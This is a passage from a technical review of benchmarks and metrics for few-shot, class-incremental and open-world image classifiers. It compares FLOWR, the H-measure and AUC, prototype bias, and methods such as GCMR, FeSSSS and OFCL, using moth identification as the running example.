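| Extreme Value Machine | 48.4 | 27.8 | 1.0 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 0.3 |
| FLOWR | 57.8 | 39.4 | 15.0 | 51.9 | 20.1 | 19.1 |

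FLOWR leads in every column for TieredImageNet. On MiniImageNet, its novel recall is 14 points below PEELER's, so it leads only on known classes and detection. The MiniImageNet figures for the Extreme Value Machine are doubtful because its two recalls imply an overall accuracy of 26 percent, while the paper reports 30 percent.

All these recalls come from thresholds at which each method flags only 15 percent of the first images of novel classes, so on average the classifier misses more than four of the five new classes when they first appear. Flagging so few images helps known recall, so FLOWR's 58 percent is a poor guide to the known recall of a classifier set to catch most new species.

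Shuffling the images also makes arrival time very informative about novelty. The first of a class's ten images usually comes early, and a random image of another class comes after it with probability 10/11. A detector that ignored the content of the images and treated earlier ones as more likely to be novel would have an AUC of about 91 percent. FLOWR can use some of this information because its prior for a new class falls as images accumulate, whereas a fixed distance threshold can't. The effect on the published results was probably small, since replacing the restaurant process with equal probabilities lowered the H-measure on TieredImageNet only from 15.0 to 13.5 percent.

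### Streams that start with many pre-trained classes

The large-context setting is closer to a moth classifier with a long species list. The classifier starts with 64 pre-trained classes on MiniImageNet or 200 on TieredImageNet, and five novel classes are again added to the stream. With ten images per class, the streams have 690 and 2,050 images. This setting also uses different thresholds, at which each method flags 60 percent of the first images of novel classes.

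The next table shows results on MiniImageNet, in percent. Attention Attractor Networks and ACastle both combine a classifier for the pre-trained classes with a few-shot learner for new ones.

| Method | Known recall | Novel recall | Overall accuracy | H-measure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nearest class mean | 23.1 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Prototypical networks | 30.2 | 9.4 | 28.7 | 2.7 |
| Extreme Value Machine | 16.2 | 5.9 | 15.4 | 0.9 |
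| Attention Attractor Networks | 25.1 | 39.1 | 26.1 | 14.4 |
| ACastle | 28.0 | 12.1 | 26.4 | 3.5 |
| FLOWR | 19.3 | 51.2 | 21.6 | 25.4 |

PEELER is missing because its version for many classes has to be retrained from scratch whenever a class is added. The Extreme Value Machine would have taken about two weeks, so the team gave it only 50 images per pre-trained class, which probably hurt its results.

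FLOWR recognises 51.15 percent of the images from newly met classes but only 19.33 percent of those from pre-trained classes. Prototypical networks recognise 9.35 and 30.22 percent, respectively. Their 9.35 percent amounts to fewer than five correct answers on 50 novel images, and three of those come from flagging three of the five first images (60 percent) as novel. On the later images, where the classifier has to name the class, their recall is only about 4 percent.

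FLOWR's overall accuracy is still seven points lower, because 93 percent of the stream comes from pre-trained classes. With the same known and novel recall, FLOWR would classify more images correctly than prototypical networks only in streams where more than about 21 percent of images came from novel classes. On TieredImageNet, FLOWR has 24 percent known recall and 48 percent novel recall, and its overall accuracy is 25 percent, again well below the best method's 33 percent.

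### Do the zero counts explain the reversal?

FLOWR starts the counts of the pre-trained classes at zero, even though it has already trained on many images of each. Willes and colleagues justify this by saying that the stream may differ from the training data, and they tried no other value. This choice probably accounts for only a small part of the low recall on pre-trained classes.

A pre-trained class has a count of zero only until its first image in the stream, so the zero can affect the prediction for only one in ten of its images. Even if the zero caused FLOWR to misclassify all of those first images, removing it would raise known recall only from 19 to 29 percent, still far below 51 percent. After the first image, the counts of pre-trained and novel classes grow at the same average pace. The printed pseudocode gives novel classes a small head start (a count of two after the first image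 instead of one), but this matters less as images accumulate.

The formula also gives a negative probability to any class with a count of zero when $a = 0.5$. The program must therefore handle these classes in some other way, but the paper doesn't explain how, so the exact effect is hard to predict.

Two other results in the paper also suggest that the counts aren't the main cause. Attention Attractor Networks don't use the count-based prior, yet their novel recall is 14 points higher than their known recall. In the small-context comparison, replacing that prior with equal probabilities changed the gap between known and novel recall by less than three points.

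The shapes of the Gaussians may matter more. FLOWR keeps the pre-trained classes fixed during the stream, because updating them made accuracy worse. A newly added class has a wide Gaussian, so FLOWR can assign it images that lie some distance from the centre of their own pre-trained class. Training also includes an extra loss that rewards recognising a new class from a single example. Novel images have an advantage because, once FLOWR has narrowed an image down to the newly added classes, it chooses among at most five options instead of 64.

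Raising the starting count of each pre-trained class to 500 would probably increase known recall and lower novel recall, because the prior would then favour such a class by about 1,000 to one over a class with a single image. Running the same streams with several starting counts would show how much of the reversal the counts explain.

### What the two accuracies reveal about precision

Precision depends on which classes the misclassified images were assigned to, and recall on each group doesn't show this. On MiniImageNet, FLOWR correctly classifies about 124 of the 640 images from pre-trained classes and 26 of the 50 from novel classes.

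If all the wrong answers were names of pre-trained classes, known precision would be 19 percent and novel precision 100 percent. If they were all "novel" or names of newly met classes, known precision would be 100 percent and novel precision about 5 percent. Both cases fit the published recalls, so an ecologist counting listed moths couldn't tell from them whether the counts are nearly all correct or mostly wrong.

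If even one in ten images from the pre-trained classes were flagged or given the name of a new class, novel precision would be at most 29 percent.

Novel images are even rarer when only detection is measured, because Willes and colleagues then count an image as novel only if it is the first of its class. A MiniImageNet stream therefore has five novel images and 685 others. If a classifier flagged 60 percent of the novel images (three of the five) and 10 percent of the others, only about 4 percent of its flags would be correct. At the same rates on TieredImageNet, where five of 2,050 images are novel, about 1.4 percent would be correct.

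### The H-measure and AUC

Reporting recall at a fixed detection rate improves on the standard few-shot test, which sets no threshold. Willes and colleagues also want to replace AUC, relying on Hand's argument in *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) about how to weigh the two kinds of error.

Let $c$ be the cost of a false alarm and $1-c$ the cost of a missed novelty. For each value of $c$, choose the threshold with the lowest total cost, then average that lowest cost over a range of values of $c$. The result depends on how much weight each value gets. If the weights follow the distribution of the classifier's own scores, then

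$$\text{average cost} = 2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC})$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. Comparing two classifiers by AUC thus amounts to assuming different costs for each of them, as Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, explain. The costs should depend on the application instead. A missed moth species is equally serious whichever program misses it. The H-measure uses the same weights for every classifier and reports how much the classifier reduces the average cost compared with one that can't separate the two groups at all.

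Willes and colleagues illustrate the difference between AUC and the H-measure by comparing two detectors on TieredImageNet. PEELER has an AUC of 55.0 percent and the Extreme Value Machine 53.2 percent, although their performance at particular thresholds differs a lot. Their H-measures are 2.4 and 1.0 percent with the default weights, and 0.15 and 0.14 percent with weights that emphasise higher values of $c$. This is a weak case against AUC, since every measure ranks PEELER first. It also shows that the H-measure can hide the difference between two detectors under some weights.

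The default weights, a Beta(2,2) distribution, treat false alarms and misses symmetrically. With unbalanced data, they barely penalize a classifier for ignoring the rare class entirely. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) therefore recommended different weights for such data, which usually penalize missing a member of the rare class more than a false alarm. Willes and colleagues still used the old default, although first images of novel classes make up only 3.3 percent of the small-context streams and less than 1 percent of the large-context ones.

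The choice of weights can matter a lot. For example, a detector that flags 60 percent of the novel images and 10 percent of the others has an AUC of 75 percent. If novel images make up 3.3 percent of the stream, its H-measure is about 3 percent with the old weights and about 11 percent with the new ones. So an H-measure of 1 or 2 percent doesn't prove that a method can't detect novel classes, although the FLOWR paper draws that conclusion about prototypical networks.

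Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reject the claim that AUC is incoherent. As the probability that two random items are in the right order, it means the same thing for every classifier. They also show that it can measure costs consistently if the user doesn't always choose the best threshold. Suppose the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen item and all balances between the two kinds of error are equally likely. Then the expected loss is

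$$\frac{1-\text{AUC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

for every classifier. The loss is 1/4 even with perfect ranking, because many of the random thresholds are bad. Flach and colleagues consider it too optimistic to assume that users always find the best threshold, and they describe the choice of Beta(2,2) as no less arbitrary than equal weights.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that AUC measures how well the scores separate two groups, but argue that users rarely need this because items don't normally arrive in pairs with one from each group. A camera trap, for example, doesn't supply pairs of moths, one known and one novel, to be told apart.

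Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, expresses AUC as an average of the Youden index (here, novel recall minus the false-alarm rate) over cutoffs. AUC gives equal weight to flagging the top 10 percent of items, the top 20 percent, and so on. If an expert has time to check only 5 percent of the photographs, 95 percent of the weight goes to cutoffs the expert would never use. Baranovski proposes averaging instead over the cutoffs that a particular decision maker would use, with the same policy for every model.

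Willes and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call comparisons based on AUC invalid, since AUC is still a consistent measure of ranking. Their concern about its relevance is reasonable, but an expert can't predict the number of false alarms from the H-measure either. To estimate that number, the developer needs novel precision and recall at the intended threshold and a realistic base rate.

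### Similar streams in later work

Two papers from 2025 each keep part of the FLOWR setup. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) keeps the timing, so the model predicts the class of each image and receives the correct label one step later. The model's score depends on all its predictions, including those it makes before it has seen any labels. Each stream has a preset number of classes and a fixed number of images per class, so the test doesn't measure how a classifier handles an open-ended list of classes.

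In *Improving Open-world Continual Learning under the Constraints of Scarce Labeled Data* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), new classes arrive in a sequence of tasks, each with a few labelled examples, so the classifier receives its examples in batches instead of one label after each prediction. Items of unknown classes can still appear during testing.

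## Benchmarks that add few-shot classes in rounds

Few-shot class-incremental learning benchmarks also supply labels in batches, but they measure only how well a classifier accommodates new classes. The classifier never has to reject anything, because every test item belongs to a class it has already learned, and it is given its training examples rather than having to find them.

Researchers most often use CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images and 100 test images for each of its 100 classes. The standard protocol has four steps:

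1. The classifier trains on all 500 images of each of 60 known classes.
2. In the first round, it receives five images of each of five novel classes. The images from step 1 are no longer available.
3. It then classifies the test images of all 65 classes, without being told whether an image shows a known or a novel class.
4. Seven more rounds follow, with five novel classes each.

The last test has 6,000 images of known classes and 4,000 of novel ones. Researchers divide miniImageNet the same way. For CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, they start with 100 known species and add ten more in each of ten rounds. *Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) still follows the CIFAR-100 protocol but also tests 80 rounds on ImageNet.

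*Learning to Curate What You Generate for Generalizable Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) starts with only five known classes on CIFAR-100 and describes this as more realistic. That depends on the application, since a moth classifier with a regional checklist of several hundred species is closer to the standard protocol.

### How overall accuracy hides the novel classes

Most papers report overall accuracy after each round. Suppose a classifier recognises 75 percent of the images from known classes and none from novel ones. After the last round, its overall accuracy is

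$$\frac{60 \times 75 + 40 \times 0}{100} = 45 \text{ percent}$$

The problem is worse in early rounds. In *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning from an Open-Set Perspective*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) note that a classifier with 100 percent accuracy on known classes and 0 percent on novel ones would score 92.3 percent after the first round.

*Rethinking Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (Tang et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical "Lazy" model that keeps 85 percent accuracy on known classes and learns nothing else. Its overall accuracy, averaged over the initial test and the eight rounds, would be 65.5 percent. Peng and colleagues' method, which does learn novel classes, starts at 79 percent on CIFAR-100 and averages 63.2 percent. Measures of forgetting wouldn't reveal the Lazy model's failure to learn either, because its accuracy on known classes never falls.

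Bhatti and colleagues trained a real classifier of this kind on seven CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten without updating it. It labeled every image from the three novel classes as a known class, but its overall accuracy was still about 43 percent.

### The harmonic mean and other measures

Peng and colleagues propose also reporting the harmonic mean of known recall (accuracy on the known classes) and novel recall (accuracy on all the novel classes added so far). This mean, which F1 also uses to combine precision and recall, is zero for a classifier with 75 percent known recall and 0 percent novel recall.

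The table uses final-round CIFAR-100 results from *Consistency-Driven Calibration and Matching for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces ConCM. The last two columns give the recalls for known and novel classes, calculated from the overall accuracy and the harmonic mean. The calculation uses the fact that 60 percent of the test images show known classes, and it assumes that known classes have the higher recall. All figures are percentages.

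| Method | Overall accuracy | Harmonic mean | Known recall | Novel recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FACL | 56.7 | 30.2 | 82 | 18 |
| NC-FSCIL | 56.1 | 41.9 | 74 | 29 |
| OrCo | 52.2 | 49.6 | 58 | 43 |
| ConCM | 58.3 | 52.5 | 69 | 42 |

OrCo has the lowest overall accuracy of the four methods but the highest recall on novel classes. Choosing between FACL and OrCo by overall accuracy would favor FACL, which misses more than four in five images of novel classes.

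Using fewer examples per novel class also lowers novel recall much more than overall accuracy. With five examples per novel class, the method of Peng and colleagues ends at 54.1 percent overall accuracy and a harmonic mean of 50.6 percent. With one example, it ends at 47.5 and 26.5 percent. By the same calculation, novel recall falls from about 43 to 16 percent.

*Bias Mitigating Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) criticizes the harmonic mean because high accuracy on known classes still raises it. For example, if novel recall stays at 20 percent and known recall rises from 60 to 80 percent, the harmonic mean rises from 30 to 32 percent, although the gap has grown. The paper instead proposes the ratio of the two accuracies, which shows the imbalance directly. However, a classifier with 10 percent accuracy on both groups would get a perfect ratio.

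Tang and colleagues propose a "generalized accuracy" with an adjustable weight $\alpha$ for the known classes. With $B$ known classes recognised at an accuracy of $A_b$ and $N$ novel ones at $A_i$, it is equivalent to

$$\text{gAcc}(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha B A_b + N A_i}{\alpha B + N}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is overall accuracy, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is accuracy on the novel classes alone. They average it over all values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 to get a single score. After the last round, the classifier with 75 percent accuracy on base classes and 0 percent on novel classes scores 29 percent on this average, compared with 45 percent on overall accuracy.

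*Learning While Inferring* (2026) takes the harmonic mean over individual classes instead of over two groups, so one class with very low accuracy can sharply lower the score. If 99 classes have an accuracy of 60 percent and one has 1 percent, the score is 38 percent.

All of these measures build in a weighting of the groups. Reporting the two recalls separately avoids this and lets users weight them by the expected base rate. *CASP* (2026) partly does this by listing the final accuracy on new classes next to the overall figures.

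### Why known classes absorb novel ones

Most methods freeze the network after the initial training and add a prototype for each novel class. An image from a novel class then often lies closer to the prototype of a known class than to that of its own class.

First, prototypes from few examples are noisy. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own*, explain how this systematically favours classes with many examples. Suppose the features of every image have length one, $\mu$ is the true mean of a class and $m$ is the mean of $n$ examples. Features specific to individual images, such as the background, don't fully cancel out in a small sample, so they make $m$ longer:

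$$\mathbb{E}\|m\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{1-\|\mu\|^2}{n}$$

The classifier rescales each prototype $m$ to length one before comparing it with an image. Because $m$ is longer than the true mean $\mu$, rescaling reduces the similarity to roughly $\|\mu\|/\|m\|$ of what $\mu$ would give.

If $\|\mu\|^2$ is 0.5, an image has an average similarity of about 0.71 to a prototype made from 500 examples of its class, 0.65 with five examples and 0.50 with one. If an image with these similarities also had a similarity of 0.68 to a different, known class, the classifier would choose the correct class with the 500-example prototype but the known class with either of the other two. Kim and Baek correct for this by lengthening few-shot prototypes. They estimate the correction from the similarity between different examples of the class, so they need at least two.

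Second, the initial training shaped the features to tell the known classes apart, so they may not capture details that matter only for novel ones. Tang and colleagues found that using features from earlier layers of a network improved accuracy on novel classes by up to 15 percent but made performance on the known classes somewhat worse. The final layers had evidently lost information that was useful for the novel classes.

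An experiment by Peng and colleagues on CIFAR-100 helps compare the two explanations. To balance the prototypes, they used only five images for each known class, as for the novel classes. This modestly raised the harmonic mean after the last round, from 27.4 to 31.4 percent. The result probably understates the effect of noise, because they chose the five images closest to the class mean.

Changing the features made a bigger difference. Peng and colleagues trained with a loss that packs each class tightly, and added extra layers that they discarded after training, which left the remaining features less specialised. Overall accuracy was 49.5 percent whether or not they trained with the extra layers, but the harmonic mean rose from 25.2 percent without them to 43.8 percent with them. This implies that novel recall rose from about 15 to 35 percent.

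Classifiers also tend to mistake novel classes for similar known ones. In *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Training-Free Prototype Calibration*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) examined the novel images that a prototypical network misclassified. In the first round, the network assigned 73 percent of them to one of the ten known classes most similar to the true class. Random errors would put at most 17 percent there. (The paper gives identical figures for CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, so one of the two tables is presumably a copy.) For moths, this would mean that most misclassified images of a newly added species are counted as one of its closest listed relatives.

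### What absorption does to precision

Labeling an image from a novel class as a known class lowers recall for the novel class and precision for the known one. These papers don't report precision for known or novel classes, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues publish the share of images misclassified from one group into the other, which puts an upper limit on precision for each group.

The table compares two methods on CIFAR-100. FACT reserves space for future classes during the initial training. TEEN, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, mixes each novel prototype with a weighted average of the known ones, giving more weight to similar classes. This pulls a noisy estimate towards more reliable ones, much as FLOWR's shared prior does.

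| Round | Method | Known images given a novel name | Novel images given a known name | Known precision, at most | Novel precision, at most |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | FACT | 2% | 67% | 95% | 58% |
| 1 | TEEN | 4% | 57% | 95% | 47% |
| 4 | FACT | 7% | 55% | 83% | 67% |
| 4 | TEEN | 12% | 41% | 87% | 63% |
| 8 | FACT | 12% | 49% | 73% | 74% |
| 8 | TEEN | 19% | 37% | 77% | 69% |

Over the eight rounds with FACT, the share of novel images that get a known name falls from 67 to 49 percent. The limit on known precision still falls from 95 to 73 percent, because the base rate of novel images rises from 8 to 40 percent and the number that get a known name therefore increases from 333 to 1,971. The rising base rate also raises the limit on novel precision.

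Actual precision is lower, since the classifier also confuses classes within each group. For the last round on miniImageNet, it can be estimated by combining these crossing rates with the accuracies that Wang, Chen and colleagues report:

- FACT has a known precision of about 53 percent and a known recall of 73 percent. Its novel precision is about 30 percent and its novel recall 12 percent.
- TEEN has a known precision of about 69 percent and a known recall of 67 percent. Its novel precision is about 28 percent and its novel recall 29 percent.

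The experiments in the two papers may not be exactly the same, so these are rough estimates. They suggest that TEEN's correction lowers known recall by six points but raises known precision by about 16 points and novel recall by about 17. An ecologist counting known species might well accept that trade-off. But novel precision hardly changes, and more than two-thirds of novel-class predictions are still wrong.

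Later methods reduce the bias but don't remove it. On miniImageNet, ConCM's novel recall is 67 percent after the first round and 44 percent after the last, compared with 20 and 11 percent for plain prototypes. *SAFA-SNN* (2025) still finds that images of novel classes are misclassified as known classes much more often than the reverse.

### Setting a limit on forgetting

A developer may want to decide in advance how much known recall to give up. Paramonov, Ozay and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Forgetting Mechanism for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, offer a simple way to do this when each novel class has only one example:

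1. Train the network on the known classes, store their prototypes and freeze the network.
2. Choose a forgetting budget, such as a loss of 5 percentage points of known recall.
3. Using test images of known classes, find the distance threshold that costs exactly this much if every image beyond it counts as novel.
4. After deployment, store the single example of each novel class as its prototype.
5. If a new image is further than the threshold from every known prototype, give it the name of the nearest novel prototype. Otherwise, give it the name of the nearest known one.

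For example, suppose species A has its prototype at 0 on a line and the threshold is 1.5. Photographs of species C centre on 3, but its only labelled example is an unusual one at 5. A nearest-prototype rule assigns a photograph at 2.2 to A. The new rule assigns it to C because it is too far from A. But the new rule also assigns an unusual photograph of A at −1.6 to C, although C's prototype is much further away than A's.

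The novel examples don't affect whether an image counts as known, so the developer can measure the loss before deployment. The guarantee assumes that images of known classes will keep looking like the test images. If a camera trap has different lighting, for example, more known moths may fall beyond the threshold.

Paramonov and colleagues added one or five classes in a single step instead of over eight rounds. With a frozen network and stored prototypes, the final classifier would be the same if the classes arrived one at a time. The table shows novel recall on CIFAR-100, with 50 known classes and one example per novel class. Each row uses a ResNet-18 with a different method of initial training.

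| Initial training | One class: ordinary rule | One class: 2-point budget | One class: 5-point budget | Five classes: ordinary rule | Five classes: 2-point budget | Five classes: 5-point budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prototypical networks | 11.3% | 16.3% | 35.5% | 13.1% | 15.9% | 32.5% |
| SAVC | 16.5% | 22.5% | 43.8% | 13.6% | 17.1% | 30.4% |
| OrCo | 17.2% | 26.2% | 39.4% | 10.1% | 12.7% | 22.5% |
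| FACT | 17.3% | 29.3% | 48.3% | 17.0% | 21.0% | 35.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, the gain on CIFAR-100 is up to 30 points for a loss of 2, but the largest gain in the paper's results at that loss is 12 points. A gain of about 30 points requires allowing a loss of up to 5.

Allowing even a small loss on known classes can greatly reduce novel precision. If each class has 100 test images, a 5-point loss on 50 known classes means that the classifier gives novel names to at least 250 images of known classes. With FACT and one novel class, the classifier also names about 48 novel images correctly, so novel precision is at most 16 percent. With five novel classes, the limit is about 42 percent. For a rare moth species, allowing a 5-point loss could produce far more false records than real ones.

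The method is mainly useful with one or two examples, because Paramonov and colleagues found the ordinary rule does better from three onwards. They suggest switching to the ordinary rule once enough examples have accumulated. The benefit also depends on the features. In a test on a different dataset with features from DINOv2, a large pre-trained network, the 5-point budget raised novel recall from 61 to 87 percent for one class but slightly lowered it for five.

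### Generative co-memory regularization

Training a classifier further on novel examples alone can destroy its performance on known classes, as the authorship experiment showed. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Few-shot Class-Incremental Learning via Generative Co-Memory Regularization*, continue the training but use two small memories to limit the damage. Their method, GCMR, works as follows:

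1. It starts with a vision transformer, a type of image network, pre-trained on ImageNet. It fine-tunes this network on the known classes with two tasks: naming the class, and reconstructing an image's features after hiding 75 percent of them. The second task encourages features that are useful beyond the known classes.
2. It freezes the network and fills the two memories. The representation memory holds the mean features of each class, and the weight memory holds the weights of the small classifier on top of the network.
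3. In each round, it starts from the stored weights and trains only the small classifier. The training rewards naming the novel examples correctly, naming the stored class means correctly, and keeping novel examples apart from the means of other classes.
4. It adds the means of the novel classes to the first memory and updates the second.

The stored means do a similar job to replay, with one point per class instead of a set of old images.

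Bao and colleagues report only overall accuracy. The next table compares GCMR on CIFAR-100 with a hypothetical classifier that keeps GCMR's initial accuracy on known classes and never predicts a novel class.

| Round | Classes | GCMR | Ignoring novel classes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 65 | 78.0% | 78.9% |
| 2 | 70 | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| 3 | 75 | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| 4 | 80 | 68.7% | 64.1% |
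| 5 | 85 | 66.1% | 60.4% |
| 6 | 90 | 63.6% | 57.0% |
| 7 | 95 | 61.6% | 54.0% |
| 8 | 100 | 58.8% | 51.3% |

After the first round, learning the novel classes gives a lower score than ignoring them would. GCMR's final lead of 7.5 points shows that it learns something about them, but not how much. Its novel recall is only 19 percent if its known recall is still 85.5 percent, but 42 percent if known recall has fallen to 70 percent.

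The memories also seem to contribute less than the network does. With a small network that has no pre-training, GCMR ends at 56.2 percent and NC-FSCIL at 56.1. Bao and colleagues say that the two memories complement each other, and on CIFAR-100 the chosen balance gives the best final accuracy, 58.8 percent against 56.1 and 58.3 at the two extremes. On miniImageNet, though, one extreme is more accurate than the chosen balance, at 60.6 percent against 59.9.

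Larger pre-trained models affect the results much more. Bao and colleagues report that PriViLege, which uses a pre-trained vision and language model, had 90.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 before the first round and 86.1 percent after the last. Unless its known recall rose, its novel recall must be at least 79 percent. As with CLIP, the model may have already seen some of the novel classes during pre-training. Bao and colleagues warn that pre-training on ImageNet leaks information into tests on miniImageNet, a subset of ImageNet.

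The advantage doesn't hold for every kind of image. In a comparison by Kim and Baek, PriViLege averages only 46 percent over the rounds on aircraft models and 47 percent on car models, where the classes differ in small details, as related moth species do. Their method, STAND, reaches 77 and 86 percent with a much smaller network trained to imitate a large pre-trained one.

On the aircraft images, ordinary imitation training brought the small network's accuracy fairly close to the large one's on known classes, but to only about half of it on novel classes. A developer who shrinks a model to run on a camera trap could easily miss this loss by testing only on the original species.

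## Benchmarks that add classes while unknown ones keep arriving

A classifier in a camera trap still has to reject unknown species after it learns new ones. Few-shot class-incremental benchmarks don't test this, because every test image belongs to a class the classifier has already learned. In the protocol that Bendale and Boult proposed in 2014, the classifier learns new classes in steps, and each test also includes images of classes it hasn't learned.

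### The nearest non-outlier algorithm

Bendale and Boult tested their classifier, the nearest non-outlier algorithm, under this protocol. Its score for each class falls with distance from the class mean and reaches zero at a radius $\tau$. It flags an image as unknown if no class scores above zero. To choose $\tau$, they treat some of the training classes as unknown, find the radius with the best F1, and average the results over several such splits.

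The radius then stays fixed, so every added class creates another ball of radius $\tau$ in which the classifier accepts images. Recall for the classes that remain unlearned can therefore only fall or stay the same.

Bendale and Boult's experiments used ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 500 reserved as unknowns. One series grew from 50 known classes to 200, and another from 200 to 500. They tested each series with 100, 200 and 500 unknown classes, and compared their algorithm with an ordinary nearest-mean classifier, which never rejects an input as unknown.

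The ordinary classifier's accuracy dropped sharply when the tests included unknown classes, and dropped further when there were more of them. The nearest non-outlier algorithm lost much less accuracy. With 500 learned and 500 unknown classes, its accuracy was almost 74 percent higher than the ordinary classifier's, in relative terms. As the number of learned classes grew, its accuracy on tests without unknown classes fell towards its accuracy on tests with them, which stayed fairly stable. Bendale and Boult conjecture that closed-world recognition turns into open-world recognition as the number of classes grows.

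Part of this convergence may be arithmetic. The plots seem to show accuracy pooled over all test images. If the classifier correctly names a share $a$ of the images from $K$ learned classes and flags a share $r$ of those from $U$ unknown ones, then

$$\text{accuracy with unknowns} - a = \frac{U}{K+U}(r-a)$$

With 100 unknown classes, the fraction on the right falls from 2/3 to 1/3 as $K$ grows from 50 to 200. The gap would halve even if the classifier's performance on each group stayed the same.

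The 74 percent improvement also looks less dramatic when half of the test images are unknown. A classifier that never rejects then scores half of its closed-set accuracy, and improving on that by 74 percent brings the new algorithm to about 87 percent of the closed-set accuracy.

Bendale and Boult also tried a threshold on softmax confidence, which was hardly better than never rejecting. Softmax confidence was the best detection score in the authorship experiment, but the classifier there was very different. It was a fine-tuned language model, whereas Bendale and Boult applied softmax to distances to class means, which has the overconfidence problem described earlier.

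The radius doesn't seem to need precise tuning. Changing it by 20 percent had only a small effect, although much smaller values made the classifier reject many correct predictions. However, every ImageNet class had at least 660 training images, and the protocol supplied labels for new classes whether or not the classifier had flagged them. The stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well prototypes made from five images would work.

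### Rounds of unpredictable size

Ahmad, Dhamija and colleagues tested the few-shot case in *Variable Few Shot Class Incremental and Open World Learning* (2022). They object that benchmarks usually fix the number of new classes and examples. For example, a system designed to add five species at a time, with five photographs each, might have to wait months until five species have enough photographs, then discard any extra photographs. In their variable setting, the number of new classes in a round can vary up to a maximum of five or ten, as can the number of examples per class.

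In the open-world version, the classifier must also detect new items. As in the authorship experiment, it receives labels only for those it flags. The unknown images in each test belong to the classes added in the next round.

On the CUB-200 bird photographs, the classifier starts with 100 species and 30 images of each, and the other 100 species arrive over 15 or 30 rounds. Ahmad and colleagues' method, FeSSSS, joins the features of two frozen networks, one trained on the labelled birds and the other on a large unlabelled image collection. A small classifier on top continues to train, using the stored mean of each old class to limit forgetting. The comparison method, CEC, updates only its classifier and uses a graph model to pass information between rounds.

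Each method flags images whose confidence falls below a threshold. The team set this threshold to accept 95 or 90 percent of images from the original species, then kept it fixed. The table shows percentages averaged over all rounds and settings. "Learned" includes the original and added species.

| Method and threshold | Accuracy on learned species | Learned images accepted | Unlearned images flagged | New training images flagged |
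|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FeSSSS, 95% | 57.2 | 79.8 | 35.7 | 46.0 |
| FeSSSS, 90% | 54.9 | 71.5 | 50.4 | 61.3 |
| CEC, 95% | 52.4 | 70.9 | 49.4 | 41.5 |
| CEC, 90% | 49.3 | 61.7 | 64.9 | 51.7 |

A threshold meant to accept 95 percent of images from learned classes accepts only 80 percent with FeSSSS and 71 percent with CEC. Softmax confidence tends to fall as classes are added, and it is probably already low for species with few examples. A developer who sets the threshold once, before deployment, could get four or more times as many false alarms as planned.

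Lowering the requirement from 95 to 90 percent gives FeSSSS a third more labels, but its accuracy falls by two points. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra rejections of learned species. In the authorship experiment, more flagging improved accommodation because the final test had no reject option. If the classifier must still reject inputs in the final test, the threshold that brings in more labels also lowers its accuracy.

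FeSSSS and CEC may differ less in detection than they appear to in the table. FeSSSS at 90 percent and CEC at 95 percent accept almost the same share of learned images and flag almost the same share of unlearned ones. CEC's apparent advantage on unlearned species at equal settings comes mostly from a stricter effective threshold. At these matched rates, FeSSSS is still about 2.5 points more accurate at naming species.

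Novel precision is very low. Together, the detection rates and the published total detection accuracy imply that only about 4 percent of the test images show unlearned species. At that base rate, roughly 7 percent of the flags would be correct with either method, so an expert would have to check about 15 flagged photographs to find one of a new species. The experiment does not account for this checking because the classifier learns from a pool that contains only new species.

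With few examples, the classifier can also easily miss a species entirely. If it has a 46 percent chance of flagging each training image, independently of the others, it misses a species with one image 54 percent of the time and a species with three images 16 percent of the time. The real risk for three images is probably higher, because photographs of the same species tend to be missed together.

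### Why a newly learned class resembles an unlearned one

One reason is that a prototype made from few examples lies further from its own class. Suppose features vary around each class's true centre with variance 1 in each of $d$ directions. The average squared distance between a new image and the mean of $n$ examples of its class is

$$d\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The average squared distance between a species' images and its own prototype is about $d$ when the prototype is built from hundreds of examples, $1.2d$ with five and $2d$ with one. If the true centre of an unlearned species lies at a squared distance of $d$ from the centre of the well-known species A, its images lie at an average squared distance of $2d$ from A's prototype. This is as far as the images of a one-shot species lie from their own prototype.

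A threshold of $1.5d$ would work well for A but reject most images of the one-shot species. A threshold of $2.5d$ would accept those images, but also images of A's unlearned neighbour. A separate threshold for each species could help, but five examples give only a rough idea of how much a species varies.

The features can also cause errors that a better threshold can't fix. If species D and E differ only in wing spots that never helped distinguish the original species, the network may give them almost the same features. The classifier can flag both as unknown while neither is on its list. Once it learns D from five photographs, E falls within D's region, and the classifier labels it D.

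### OFCL puts a sphere around each class

OFCL, the method of Li and colleagues, addresses the threshold problem by giving each class its own radius. It has three parts:

1. For each image, OFCL picks a few learned vectors, called tokens, from a growing bank and appends them to the image's features. The tokens carry information from earlier rounds, which should reduce forgetting and overfitting.
2. It represents each class by a sphere with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Training pushes the class's own examples to within $r$ of the centre and examples of other classes in the round beyond $r + m$, where $m$ is a margin. In use, OFCL finds the nearest centre and flags the image if it lies outside that sphere.
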